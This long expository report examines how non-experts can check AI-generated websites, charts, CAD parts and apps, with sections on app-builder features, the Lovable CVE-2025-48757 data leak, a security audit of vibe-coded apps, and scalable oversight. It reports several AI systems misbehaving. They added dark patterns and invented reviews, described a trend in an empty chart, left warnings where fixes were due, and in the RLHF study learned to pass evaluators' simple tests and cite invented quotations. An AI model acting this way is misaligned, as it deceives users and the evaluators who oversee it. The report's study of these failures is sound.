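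Another aid lays out the different states of a page side by side. A booking form might appear on a phone, a tablet or a laptop, and be empty, filled in, rejected or confirmed, which makes 12 views. An owner who fills in the form correctly on her laptop sees three of them. Scripts like the ones in the 90-website audit could collect the rest. Seeing all 12 together would make a cut-off button or a blank error message much easier to spot, although someone still has to decide which states to include. The benefit to users is plausible, but again, these studies did not measure it.

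Simulated users go further: a language model works through the page and reports problems. UXAgent, cited in *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (2026), simulates usability testing of web designs this way. It is easy to tell a model to act as a blind visitor, but *ScreenAudit* (2025) explains that its report may be worthless because the model can only guess how a page would behave with a screen reader, and may invent the answer. ScreenAudit instead operates a mobile app through a real screen reader and has the model analyse the output. This gives the model real evidence, but still can't show whether a blind person would find the app tolerable to use.

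The owner could also leave the checking to the coding agent. Huq and colleagues rebuilt 24 of their sites with a *Skill*, a file of instructions and tools that an agent can consult. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and another supplied scripts for measuring contrast.

| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
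| Score on tests of the site's features | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both Skills removed most of the contrast faults, but no site became fully accessible. The blind testers compared three pairs of sites built with and without the general Skill. In the nine comparisons, they reported fewer problems with the Skill in five, the same number in three and more in one. However, the general Skill also broke many features. Luck could explain some of the 19-point drop across 24 sites, but probably not all of it, since three runs with identical settings differed by about 7 points on average between best and worst. An owner who asks for accessibility improvements after testing her site should therefore test its features again.

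### Pages that pressure their visitors

A web page can look exactly as its owner hoped and still contain features that push visitors into choices against their interests. Designers call these features *deceptive designs* or *dark patterns*. Examples include fake reviews, false claims of low stock and pre-ticked newsletter boxes.

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build a page for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Participants first asked for a product catalogue or a checkout page, then twice asked ChatGPT to increase sales or newsletter sign-ups. They had to state the goal without suggesting how to reach it. Only six of the first versions contained a deceptive design, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five each. ChatGPT came close to a warning only once, when it wrote that pre-ticking the newsletter box "needs to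 be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

The count of 20 out of 20 depends on a broad definition. Of the 101 deceptive designs in the final pages, 23 made the shop's own shoe more prominent or placed it first, which many people would call ordinary marketing. But ChatGPT also made up the data behind the pages' 11 sets of testimonials and seven low-stock messages.

Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the result. When Krauß and colleagues asked directly about the morality of the design, four raised specific concerns, such as fake reviews or offers that were hard to decline. A fifth remarked that the page "invents fake reviews" but considered it legitimate. So the question measured how many participants objected rather than how many noticed something, which must be at least five.

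The participants were not lay users, since all 20 had some programming knowledge and 17 rated themselves at least competent in web development. But 15 called themselves novices or advanced beginners in deceptive design. A real shop owner might be better at catching fake reviews, because she would know whether customers had written them. The participants were working with a fictional shop and fictional shoes, which made invented reviews harder to object to.

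Other deceptive designs can't be recognized from a still picture. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models generate 1,080 shopping website components, such as carts and sign-up boxes, and had designers examine each one. The designers found that they couldn't judge a component by its appearance alone, so the researchers also had the models describe what would trigger it and how a visitor could respond. For example, a membership box is harmless if the visitor opened it herself, but coercive if it appears when she adds shoes to her cart and has no close button.

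Chen and colleagues found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the pieces. This figure is likely too high, because the most common type was the use of colour to encourage action, and the designers sometimes relied on a model's statement that it chose red to create urgency. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Telling the models to pursue business goals such as maximizing sales raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, while telling them to follow principles of usable design lowered it by only 5.8 points. An owner who mentions sales in her request may therefore get deceptive designs she didn't ask for.

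She could find some of these faults by trying to remove an item from the cart, close the pop-up and cancel the membership, as a customer who changes her mind would. We found no study that measures how many deceptive designs non-experts notice in AI-generated pages.

### Charts that look clear

At least one study of AI-generated charts involved real novices. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people with no training in data or graphic design and no experience of charting tools, including Excel. Each used ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars in three tasks, then wrote down three to five findings per task.

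Of the 178 charts ChatGPT produced, 22 were unusable and another 20 supported little or no interpretation. ChatGPT didn't flag any of these 42 charts as a problem, though it often offered an optional "improvement". Participants still rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.7. They often trusted a chart because it looked clear, and in 60 sessions the researchers counted only three attempts to check a chart's underlying data.

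Some of the most consequential choices left no visible trace. Two participants received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings with opposite trends, because one chart used yearly averages and the other yearly totals. A small invented example shows how that can happen:

| Year | Films | Budget of each | Average budget | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
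| 2000 | 10 | $20 million | $20 million | $200 million |

The average falls by more than half while the total doubles. Both lines are correct, but someone who sees only one has no reason to suspect the other exists.

Despite the bad charts, participants recorded only 11 factually wrong findings out of roughly 180 to 300, or about 4% to 6%. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems, and none was copied from ChatGPT's text. But a true finding can still mislead, as the two budget charts show. The study also doesn't report a hit rate or false alarm rate.

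Participants who noticed a problem with a chart couldn't always fix it. Of their 16 attempts to remove clutter, 11 failed. One participant said that a single small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". Lee and colleagues recommend controls that change one property without affecting the rest, similar to the sliders in DynaVis.

The researchers then gave the same opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither produced an unusable chart. Gemini's charts averaged 0.7 design flaws and Claude's 1.1, compared with 2.5 for ChatGPT's. But Claude often left out data without mentioning it, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart. A scatterplot with some points missing is harder to catch than an empty chart, particularly if those points would have disrupted the pattern.

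Automated critics can help with visible faults. *Automated Visualization Makeovers with LLMs* (2025) tested one such critic on 72 artificial chart images with known errors, such as overlapping data and axes that don't start at zero, but didn't test its advice with users. A critic that receives only an image can't tell which rows of data are missing. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest pairing each chart with a second view that the system calculates separately from the original data, such as a count of films per year. A mismatch would alert the user to a possible error, although the two views can agree and both be wrong.

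### A hook that looks strong enough

Language models can also generate computer-aided design (CAD) models, which describe physical parts precisely enough to print or machine them. Suppose someone asks for a plastic wall hook to hold a 5 kg bag. The hook's arm sticks out 50 mm and is 20 mm wide. The bag pulls down on the end with a force of about 50 newtons, and the greatest stress, where the arm meets the wall, is

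6 × force × length / (width × thickness²) = 750 / thickness²,

with thickness in millimetres and stress in megapascals (MPa). If the plastic breaks at 50 MPa, an arm 5 mm thick is safe at 30 MPa, while an arm 3 mm thick would reach 83 MPa and snap. On the screen they are both sturdy-looking hooks, and because the user can zoom in as far as she likes, she has little sense of how thick either one is.

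A rotatable model lets her inspect the hook from every side, which would reveal a missing screw hole at the back but not the stress. For that she needs a simulated load, in which software divides the part into many small pieces, calculates the stress in each and colours the weak spots. The physics is well established, but the result depends on what she enters. If she specifies one 5 kg bag and her family hangs up two, the stress in the thicker arm doubles to 60 MPa and the reassuring colours no longer apply. Printed parts are also often weaker between layers than along them, so a simulation that assumes solid plastic can show a hook as safe when it will split.

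We found no study in which non-experts judged a mix of sound and faulty AI-generated parts, though one may exist in the engineering literature. The closest is *PR-CAD* (2026), in which experts and novices refined a part over several rounds of conversation. Novices who worked this way did better than experts limited to a single attempt, and they rated the system's usability at about 81 out of 100. This is good evidence that conversation helps people get the shape they want, but it doesn't show whether they would notice that a part is weak.

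Other evaluations leave out non-experts. For *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026), 40 volunteers with CAD experience rated whether generated designs matched the request and made geometric sense. They were not asked about the designs' strength. *ArtisanCAD* (2026) measures how many generated models are valid and how accurate their shapes are.

Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, come closer to a check that a user could run. They write small programs that test whether a part meets the geometric requirements in the request, such as having the right number of holes. Guiding generation with the tests also produced better parts than existing methods did. For the wall hook, such a test could confirm that the arm is 50 mm long, but it would check the thickness only if the request mentioned it. With a part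 this cheap, she might learn more by printing one and hanging 10 kg from it overnight.

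## What commercial app builders show their users

Most non-programmers will encounter these checking techniques in commercial app builders, which combine several of them. Someone who builds an app with Lovable or Replit gets a plan to read beforehand, a working preview they can edit by hand, and sometimes a recording of the AI agent testing its own work. The companies describe these features in detail but offer little evidence that the features help people find faults. Security faults are the hardest to find, because an app can leak its customers' data while appearing to work normally.

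### From prompt to published app

As of late 2026, the app builder Lovable has a Plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan for the user to edit and approve, and a Build mode, in which it changes the app immediately. Users can also go back through earlier versions of the plan (Lovable, *Plan mode*). Replit has a similar pair of modes and builds by default. By May 2026, Replit (2026) listed a setting for approving plans automatically, so a user in a hurry may never read a plan.

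Once the agent has built the page, the owner can use it in a live preview and adjust its appearance directly. Lovable's Visual Edits feature lets her click on an element and change its text, size or colour without a prompt, according to its creator on Product Hunt's *Lovable Visual Edits*. The feature existed by February 2025, the date of the update described in Fla's *Lovable launches Visual Edits update*. Replit's visual editor gained controls for spacing and alignment in May 2026. Like the research tools for direct editing, these features make a page easier to adjust, but they don't show how it handles orders.

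In late 2026, Lovable gave each draft of an app its own database, filled with example data. A shop owner, for example, can try out a new form field without affecting her live shop. But the example data may lack the awkward cases in her real records, such as a refunded order.

A Lovable user clicks "Publish" twice to put an app online. According to Lovable, the first click opens a dialog that shows the web address, the intended audience and a one-line security scan result. Visitors see the published version until the user publishes again, so a fault fixed in the preview can remain in the live app.

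| Stage | What the owner sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The features the agent intends to build | Whether the code will follow the plan, and any requirement nobody mentioned |
| Preview | The order page, working for the customer she signed in as | What the database would send to someone who bypassed the page |
| Visual editor | Layout, text and colours | How the app stores and fetches data |
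| Agent's own tests | The steps it tried and what happened | The steps it didn't try |
| Publish dialog | A one-line scan result | Everything the scan didn't examine |

### Watching the agent test the app

Replit (2025) introduced App Testing in September 2025 with the third version of its agent. The agent opens the app in a real browser, clicks around as a visitor would and enters made-up data when needed. According to Replit's *App Testing*, the owner can watch the cursor move, read a summary afterwards and replay a video of the session. The agent also tries to fix the problems it finds. It decides when the app has changed enough to need a test, and the feature is off in Replit's Lite mode.

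Lovable's agent can also operate an app in a browser, although it tries quicker checks first, such as reading the app's logs. Lovable's *Browser testing* describes a card in the chat for each step, a timeline the owner can open, and a final report of what the agent observed. The company warns that the agent may miss subtle differences in design or colour. Base44, another app builder, offers a testing agent that reports what passed, what failed and why. According to Base44's *Testing agent*, users can write the tests themselves or have AI generate them from the app and the chat history.

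Google's Antigravity, a platform aimed mainly at developers, records an agent's work in documents called *artifacts*, which the software developer Simon Willison described on 18 November 2025 as one of its new ideas. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* lists a plan and a task list before coding, a comparison of old and new code during it, and a "walkthrough" of the result afterwards. Users can comment on them much as they would in Google Docs. Artifacts also include screenshots and browser recordings, which a non-programmer could follow more easily than a code comparison. Google has since split the platform into several products. One of them, introduced with version 2.0, is a desktop app for launching and monitoring agents, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*.

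A recording is better evidence than an agent's written claim that everything works. If it shows a customer ordering three items at £40 each and paying £120, an owner who offers 10% off orders over £100 can see that the discount is missing. But a recording covers only the cases the agent chose. A video of 20 random presses in the maths teacher's coin app would be no more likely to show a rare fault than 20 presses of her own. Replit advises users whose tests miss something to name the important tasks, but then they have to think of the missing case themselves.

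Replit says App Testing produces apps with fewer mistakes, but gives no figures. Google says artifacts let people validate an agent's work and build trust. Both claims are plausible, but an agent that fixes more of its own mistakes doesn't make its user any better at spotting the rest. If a recording increases users' trust without helping them detect mistakes, they will over-rely on the agent more. No independent study seems to have compared people's hit rates and false alarm rates with and without any of these displays.

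### Three databases behind one page

On many websites, code on the company's server decides what to fetch from the database. Lovable's apps have tended instead to send requests directly from the visitor's browser to a database hosted by a service such as Supabase. Anyone can inspect these requests with tools built into the browser, change them and send them again. The database therefore needs its own rules, known as *row-level security*, about which rows each visitor can read or change.

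Suppose the shop's database holds two orders from Ana and one from Ben. The table shows what the database would send back under each of three rules.

| Request | Customers can read only their own orders | Anyone signed in can read every order | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana signs in, and the page asks for her orders | Ana's 2 orders | Ana's 2 orders | Ana's 2 orders |
| Ana edits the request to ask for every order | Ana's 2 orders | All 3 orders | All 3 orders |
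| A stranger asks for every order | Nothing | Nothing | All 3 orders |

The preview makes only the first request, so the owner sees the same correct page in all three cases. Signing in as Ben wouldn't help, because the page would then request only Ben's order. An agent that tested the page by clicking through it would see nothing wrong either.

A program that inspects the rules can do better, but it needs information about what the data is for. Letting everyone read every row is fine for the shop's list of products but would be disastrous for its orders. The owner knows this but may not realize that the app's rules have to account for it.

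### CVE-2025-48757

In March 2025, this problem turned up in apps built with Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding it on Linkable, a site that made web pages from LinkedIn profiles. He could read the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses, by changing one of the site's requests. Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir independently reported the same vulnerability in April.

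Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried similar changes. The script found inadequate restrictions in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and the keys that apps use to access paid services.

That percentage could be too low, because the script never signed in or looked beyond the homepage. It could also overstate leaks, because some tables are meant to be public and Palmer doesn't report how many of the 170 projects exposed private data.

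Lovable added a security scan on 24 April 2025. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right, and argued that this gave users a false sense of security. The middle column in the example above, where any customer can read everyone's orders, would pass such a scan.

On 24 May Palmer went back to Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained. The site now appeared to restrict signed-in users correctly, but when he removed the sign-in details from a request, he could read the data again. He could also add a record marked "paid" without paying. Anyone who tested the site the normal way, while signed in, would have concluded that the repair had worked.

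Palmer made the flaw public on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, its number in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official US record, Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. A non-programmer can hardly protect data from a flaw that she can't see and may never have heard of, even though she may well have accepted that responsibility.

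### Two hundred live apps

Other security flaws are common in vibe-coded apps. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. They picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were live online and ran four AI audits on each. After merging duplicates, they had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. An AI agent then tested whether an attacker could exploit each one, and two of the researchers reviewed those that remained.

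They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). About two thirds were of high or critical severity. The most widespread problem, in 64% of apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*, had earlier scanned seven vibe-coded prototypes and also found passwords or keys written into the code and missing sign-in checks.

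The 91% includes apps with only minor vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues studied only apps with public code, didn't separate those built by non-programmers from those built by professionals, and didn't audit a matched group of apps written by people. So the figure is good evidence that vibe-coded apps often go live with security flaws, but not that AI systems write less secure apps than people do, or that non-programmers are to blame.

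More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a rule that the request didn't mention, such as checking a user's permission on the server as well as in the browser. These omissions often don't change what the owner sees. A few are easier to catch, such as the sign-in code in one live app, which looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password. The comment above it read, "For now, just log them in."

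The owner of that app could have tested it many times with her real password without noticing the flaw, but a single attempt with a wrong password would have revealed it. She can also check whether customers can see each other's orders. If the address of an order page ends in 1041, she can change it to 1042 and see whether somebody else's order appears. These tests require no technical knowledge, but she has to think of acting like someone who shouldn't have access. They would still miss a database that anyone can query directly if the app's own pages request only the rows each user is allowed to see.

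Deng and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would prevent the vulnerabilities. For 70 of them, they returned the app to the point before the vulnerability appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times for each of eight set-ups. The baseline was a short request, like one a non-expert might write, given to a mid-range OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

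| Set-up | Attempts that reintroduced the vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% |
| Short request, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Short request, plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Short request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Short request, with a file of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
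| Short request to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

Asking for something "ready for production" is easy and seems worthwhile, since it cut the vulnerability rate by more than half. Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference. The detailed technical request did worst, perhaps because the agent followed it too literally, so non-experts may do better to leave out technical details they don't understand. But the experiment counted only the original vulnerability or a similar one, not any new ones the agent might have introduced. It also started with cases where an agent had already failed, so the percentages don't apply to new apps in general.

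In 90 (21%) of the 434 attempts that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk. It often left a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem. That might be enough for a professional who reads the code, but a non-programmer would not see the comment and might not understand the warning.

### What a clean scan covers

Lovable has expanded its security scanning since Palmer criticized it. On 1 June 2026, the company announced that it would automatically run a quick scan whenever someone publishes an app (Lovable, 2026). The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for problems such as missing or badly written database rules. A deep scan, which takes two to four minutes, uses AI to review the app's code.

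According to Lovable, the quick scan now flags rules that let everyone in, as well as tables with no rules. This partly answers Palmer's objection. But the scan doesn't examine the app's own code, so it can't find weak permission checks there or places where the app uses a visitor's input without checking it. Deng and colleagues found injection flaws, which arise when an app runs a visitor's input as if it were part of the program, in 54% of the apps they audited. An owner whose app passes the quick scan still knows very little about whether it has these flaws.

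The publish dialog nevertheless shows "No security issues found" when the quick scan finds nothing and no findings remain from an earlier deep scan. A non-expert could reasonably take this to mean that the app is secure. A longer message, such as "No problems found in the database rules or installed packages; app code not checked", would give the user a reason to run the deep scan. Lovable recommends a deep scan before a public launch, but on most plans someone has to start it. The company also says that its checks can't guarantee security and suggests a professional review for sensitive data.

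Replit's documentation describes a firewall that blocks malicious packages, automatic scans for newly discovered vulnerabilities in packages, and a Security Agent that audits the code before publication. The publishing screen has a button for reviewing the results. The documentation doesn't include figures on how many real vulnerabilities the tools find or how often they raise false alarms.

In the audit by Deng and colleagues, only 1,186 of 2,125 possible vulnerabilities (56%) survived the later checks, which gives some idea of how common false alarms might be. An owner who received the unchecked list would see about 11 warnings on average, six of them real. Lovable's and Replit's scanners may be more or less accurate than these four audits combined. But security specialists had to sort the real vulnerabilities from the false alarms, and a non-expert can't do that.

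### What people do with a warning

In late 2026, Lovable added another step for projects that use its built-in database. If the owner tries to publish with unresolved critical problems, a dialog lists up to three of them and offers the choices "Review", "Publish anyway" and "Try to fix". Workspace administrators can remove "Publish anyway". New workspaces on the Enterprise plan, whose customers are the most likely to have security staff, start without it. Other users can publish with critical problems by default.

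No study seems to have measured how many non-experts choose each option, or whether those who publish anyway have understood the risk. A scan protects an app only if it finds the vulnerability, the owner acts on it and the repair works. With invented figures of 80%, 50% and 80% for these steps, the share of vulnerabilities that get repaired is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32%.

Improving the scan to find 95% of them would raise this to 38%, while getting every owner to act would raise it to 64% with the current scan.

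Lovable's own evidence is thin. It reports that in its tests, ignored findings fell by about 20% once the scanner began to use records of how users had responded to earlier ones. Users may have taken the warnings more seriously, or the scanner may have stopped repeating warnings they had already dismissed. If an owner dismissed a warning about a real vulnerability because she didn't understand it, the scanner could become less likely to flag it again.

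Research on other kinds of warning suggests that general warnings may not help much. Virk and Liu highlighted a warning about errors on every analysis they showed to marketing professionals, who still missed serious flaws. A scan result is more specific, and "Try to fix" lets the owner act on it. But she can't easily tell whether the repair worked, and Linkable shows that a plausible repair can leave the data exposed. Running the scan again would help only if it can detect the remaining problem.

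A penetration test is more convincing because it attacks the running app with real requests. Lovable users can buy one from Aikido, a security company whose AI agents try to break an app's sign-in and permissions and report only the attacks that succeed. An app builder could offer a simpler version in the preview, with a button that sends the stranger's request from the earlier table and displays the response. An owner who saw Ben's order on the screen could recognize the problem without knowing what row-level security is, although an empty screen would show only that the requests the button tried had exposed nothing.

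## Whether the findings hold for more capable AI systems

Most of the experiments on checking used short programs by models that are now several generations old. They also showed people a very high proportion of faulty work, as five of them illustrate:

| Experiment | Model | Faulty share of what people judged | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP (live values) | text-davinci-003 | 8 of 10 suggestions | Python users |
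| IntelliExplain (short explanations) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All 20 tasks | Students, nearly all with an introductory Python course |
| TiCoder (test questions) | GPT-3.5 | 4 of 5 programs per task | Programmers |
| Stepwise and Phasewise (editable steps) | GPT-4 Turbo | All tasks | People proficient in Python |
| Sales analyses (plain-language descriptions) | Llama 3.1 | All 8 analyses | Marketing and sales professionals |

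Only the last group were non-programmers. In the 2026 audit, by contrast, coding agents built 90 whole websites, and 80 of them passed every test of whether their features worked.

In several other experiments, the researchers planted the faults. A planted fault usually has a known location and one clear correction so that the researchers can score people's answers. Real faults are often messier, and many come from a vague request that the model interpreted in a reasonable but unwanted way.

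Some of the findings probably don't depend on the model. The marketing professionals overlooked holidays because nothing in the analysis made them think of holidays, and a better model's analysis could have the same gap. Hit rates and false alarm rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on how common and how visible the faults are and how much output there is to check, and all three are changing.

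### When faults become rare

If p is the share of outputs with a fault, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of a person's rejections that are justified is

ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

A hypothetical reviewer who rejects half of all faulty outputs and 10% of correct ones checks 1,000 outputs from each of three AI systems.

| Faulty outputs (p) | Faulty outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Justified share of rejections | Faulty share of what she accepts |
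|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% | 36% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 56% | 12% |
| 2% | 10 | 98 | 9% | 1.1% |

She is equally good at checking in all three rows. With the best system, though, more than nine in ten of the outputs she rejects are correct, and her checking reduces the share of faulty outputs among those she accepts only from 2% to 1.1%.

Checking may still be worthwhile. She rejects about ten correct outputs for every fault she catches, so, leaving aside her time, checking is worthwhile if accepting a fault does her more than ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. A leak of her customers' orders would be that harmful, but a crooked logo wouldn't. Needless rejections can also create faults, because she will probably ask the AI system to fix something that works, and the change may break it.

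At p = 2%, her false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of her rejections to be justified. Small experiments can't measure a rate that low. ColDeco's study of helper columns was one of the few to include correct code, and people judged correct code 48 times. If their true false alarm rate had been 1%, there would have been a 62% chance of seeing no false alarms.

People may also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the effect in tasks such as looking for a rare type of blood cell, where people get into the habit of answering "no" and miss more of the rare cells. Taking a majority vote may not help much, because everyone who sees the same low rate tends to err in the same direction. Training doesn't necessarily prevent the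 effect either. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on when AI systems should pass cases to people, cites a 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

Searching an image for a known target is quite different from judging an app, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if people caught 50% of the faulty programs in an experiment where faults were common, they would probably catch a smaller share from a system that is right 98% of the time. They might also reject fewer correct programs, because they would be used to accepting what the system produces.

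### More output than anyone can inspect

A 2% fault rate for each feature does not mean a 2% fault rate for each app. If an app has 50 features, and each has an independent 2% chance of a fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Suppose the owner checks ten features and correctly finds no faults. If each feature has a 2% chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault in the other 40 is still 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%. So even if AI systems get better at each small task, people can ask for apps large enough to cancel much of the benefit.

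Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, point out that generative models can produce so much output that users feel overwhelmed. Experts can be overwhelmed too, as in the paper's example of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who concluded after four years that they could not certify the proof.

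Some checking techniques work better than others on large programs. Live values, helper columns and line-by-line translations all grow with the program, but example cases from an access-control policy stay small, and a tool such as FlowCheck can apply the same rule to a small app or a large one. However, someone has to think of the rules, and a larger app needs more of them.

### Training on human approval

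Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people can't notice a certain kind of fault, this training does little to discourage it.

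A change in the mix of faults could by itself make hit rates measured on older AI systems misleading. Suppose a system produces 100 visible faults, of which users catch 90%, and 100 hidden faults, of which they catch 10%. If training then removes 80 of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, the overall hit rate falls from 50% to about 23%, even if users still catch each kind at the same rate.

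| | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Faults caught | Hit rate | Faults accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 90 + 10 = 100 | 50% | 100 |
| After training | 20 | 100 | 18 + 10 = 28 | 23% | 92 |

In this invented example, the system produces 40% fewer faults, but the number users miss falls by only 8%. Anyone who still assumed that users catch 50% of faults would expect them to miss 60, when they actually miss 92. This happens even though the users are no worse at checking and the model hasn't tried to deceive them.

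In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training can also make faulty work more convincing. One experiment trained a small code-writing model on difficult programming problems. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human raters. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

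Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs that evaluators rejected (hit rate) | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| All judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the share that were correct hardly changed. They also spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the higher approval rate.

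The untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but Wen and colleagues found some from the trained model that passed all three to five. The trained model's code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests while the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's own tests revealed faults only in the untrained model's program. Non-programmers wouldn't care how readable the code was, but they rely even more than these student evaluators did on trying a few simple cases.

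In a parallel experiment, researchers trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 65% to 70% after it. Some of its arguments included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code for the story experiment and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model never saw the story. As a result, the model being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly, because the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded and most examples lacked the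 necessary information.

When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original pattern. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy was barely above chance and the misleading pattern still didn't return. So the older model or some other detail of the set-up must also have contributed.

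The programming results are harder to judge. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in this experiment too, and the model had to keep its programs under 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment with these flaws fixed, or repeat any of the human evaluations. The fall in the hit rate from 70% to 52% is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current models.

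Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. App builders could easily collect such feedback, since every "publish" or "undo" click is a kind of rating. If an owner published an app with a hidden fault, training on that click would reward the fault.

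In both the stories and the programs, the reward came from a weak check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. A developer who can test code thoroughly during training can therefore avoid much of the problem. Thorough testing is easier for a sorting function than for a shop's website, where correctness depends partly on what the owner wants.

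### Who produced the evidence

A coding agent may report that a faulty app works because of the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. Evidence that a separate procedure computes from the code doesn't have this weakness.

| Evidence | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A code comment, a free-form summary or a claim that everything works | The model that wrote the code | It may be wrong in the same way as the code, or invented |
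| A recording of tests the agent chose | The running app | The agent may not have tried the case that fails |
| Live values, a rule-based translation or a rule check | A fixed procedure applied to the code | The user may misread it, or the fault may lie outside what it covers |

A success report is useful only if it is much more common for correct programs than for faulty ones. Suppose 20% of an agent's programs are faulty. It reports success for 99% of the correct ones and for 90% of the faulty ones, because it rarely notices its own mistakes. After a success report, the chance of a fault is

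(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 18.5%,

which is hardly better than the original 20%. Now suppose the owner has an independent test that 99% of correct programs pass but only 30% of faulty ones do. A pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 7%, and a pass on a second, unrelated test with the same rates would lower it to about 2%. A second summary by the agent would add almost nothing, because it comes from the same understanding of the task as the first.

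A different AI model is a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code, but both may have learned the same errors from similar training data. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the code is correct than it seems.

Independent evidence can also fail to reveal errors. The students in the programming experiment ran the programs themselves, so the results were real, but they accepted faulty programs because their tests were too simple. Running the code prevents a model from making up an outcome, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to pass the few checks that people usually make. Less predictable checks would help, such as the cases that pick selects because two candidate programs give different results for them.

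### Checking an app as a form of oversight

AI safety researchers study a more general version of the owner's problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge on their own. They usually worry about future systems that outperform every human expert, but a non-programmer with a generated app already faces a similar problem.

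Terry and colleagues connect this research to interface design. They start from Norman's gulf of evaluation and divide a user's task into three parts, using the request "Write a TODO app" as an example.

| Kind of alignment | What the user and the AI system must settle | In the to-do app | A technique that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What to produce | The assistant writes back that users will be able to add and delete items | NeuroSync's editable task graph |
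| Process | How to produce it | The assistant says which software libraries it will use | Stepwise's list of assumptions and actions |
| Evaluation | Whether the result is right | The user runs the app safely and checks that it meets her needs | Live values or example cases |

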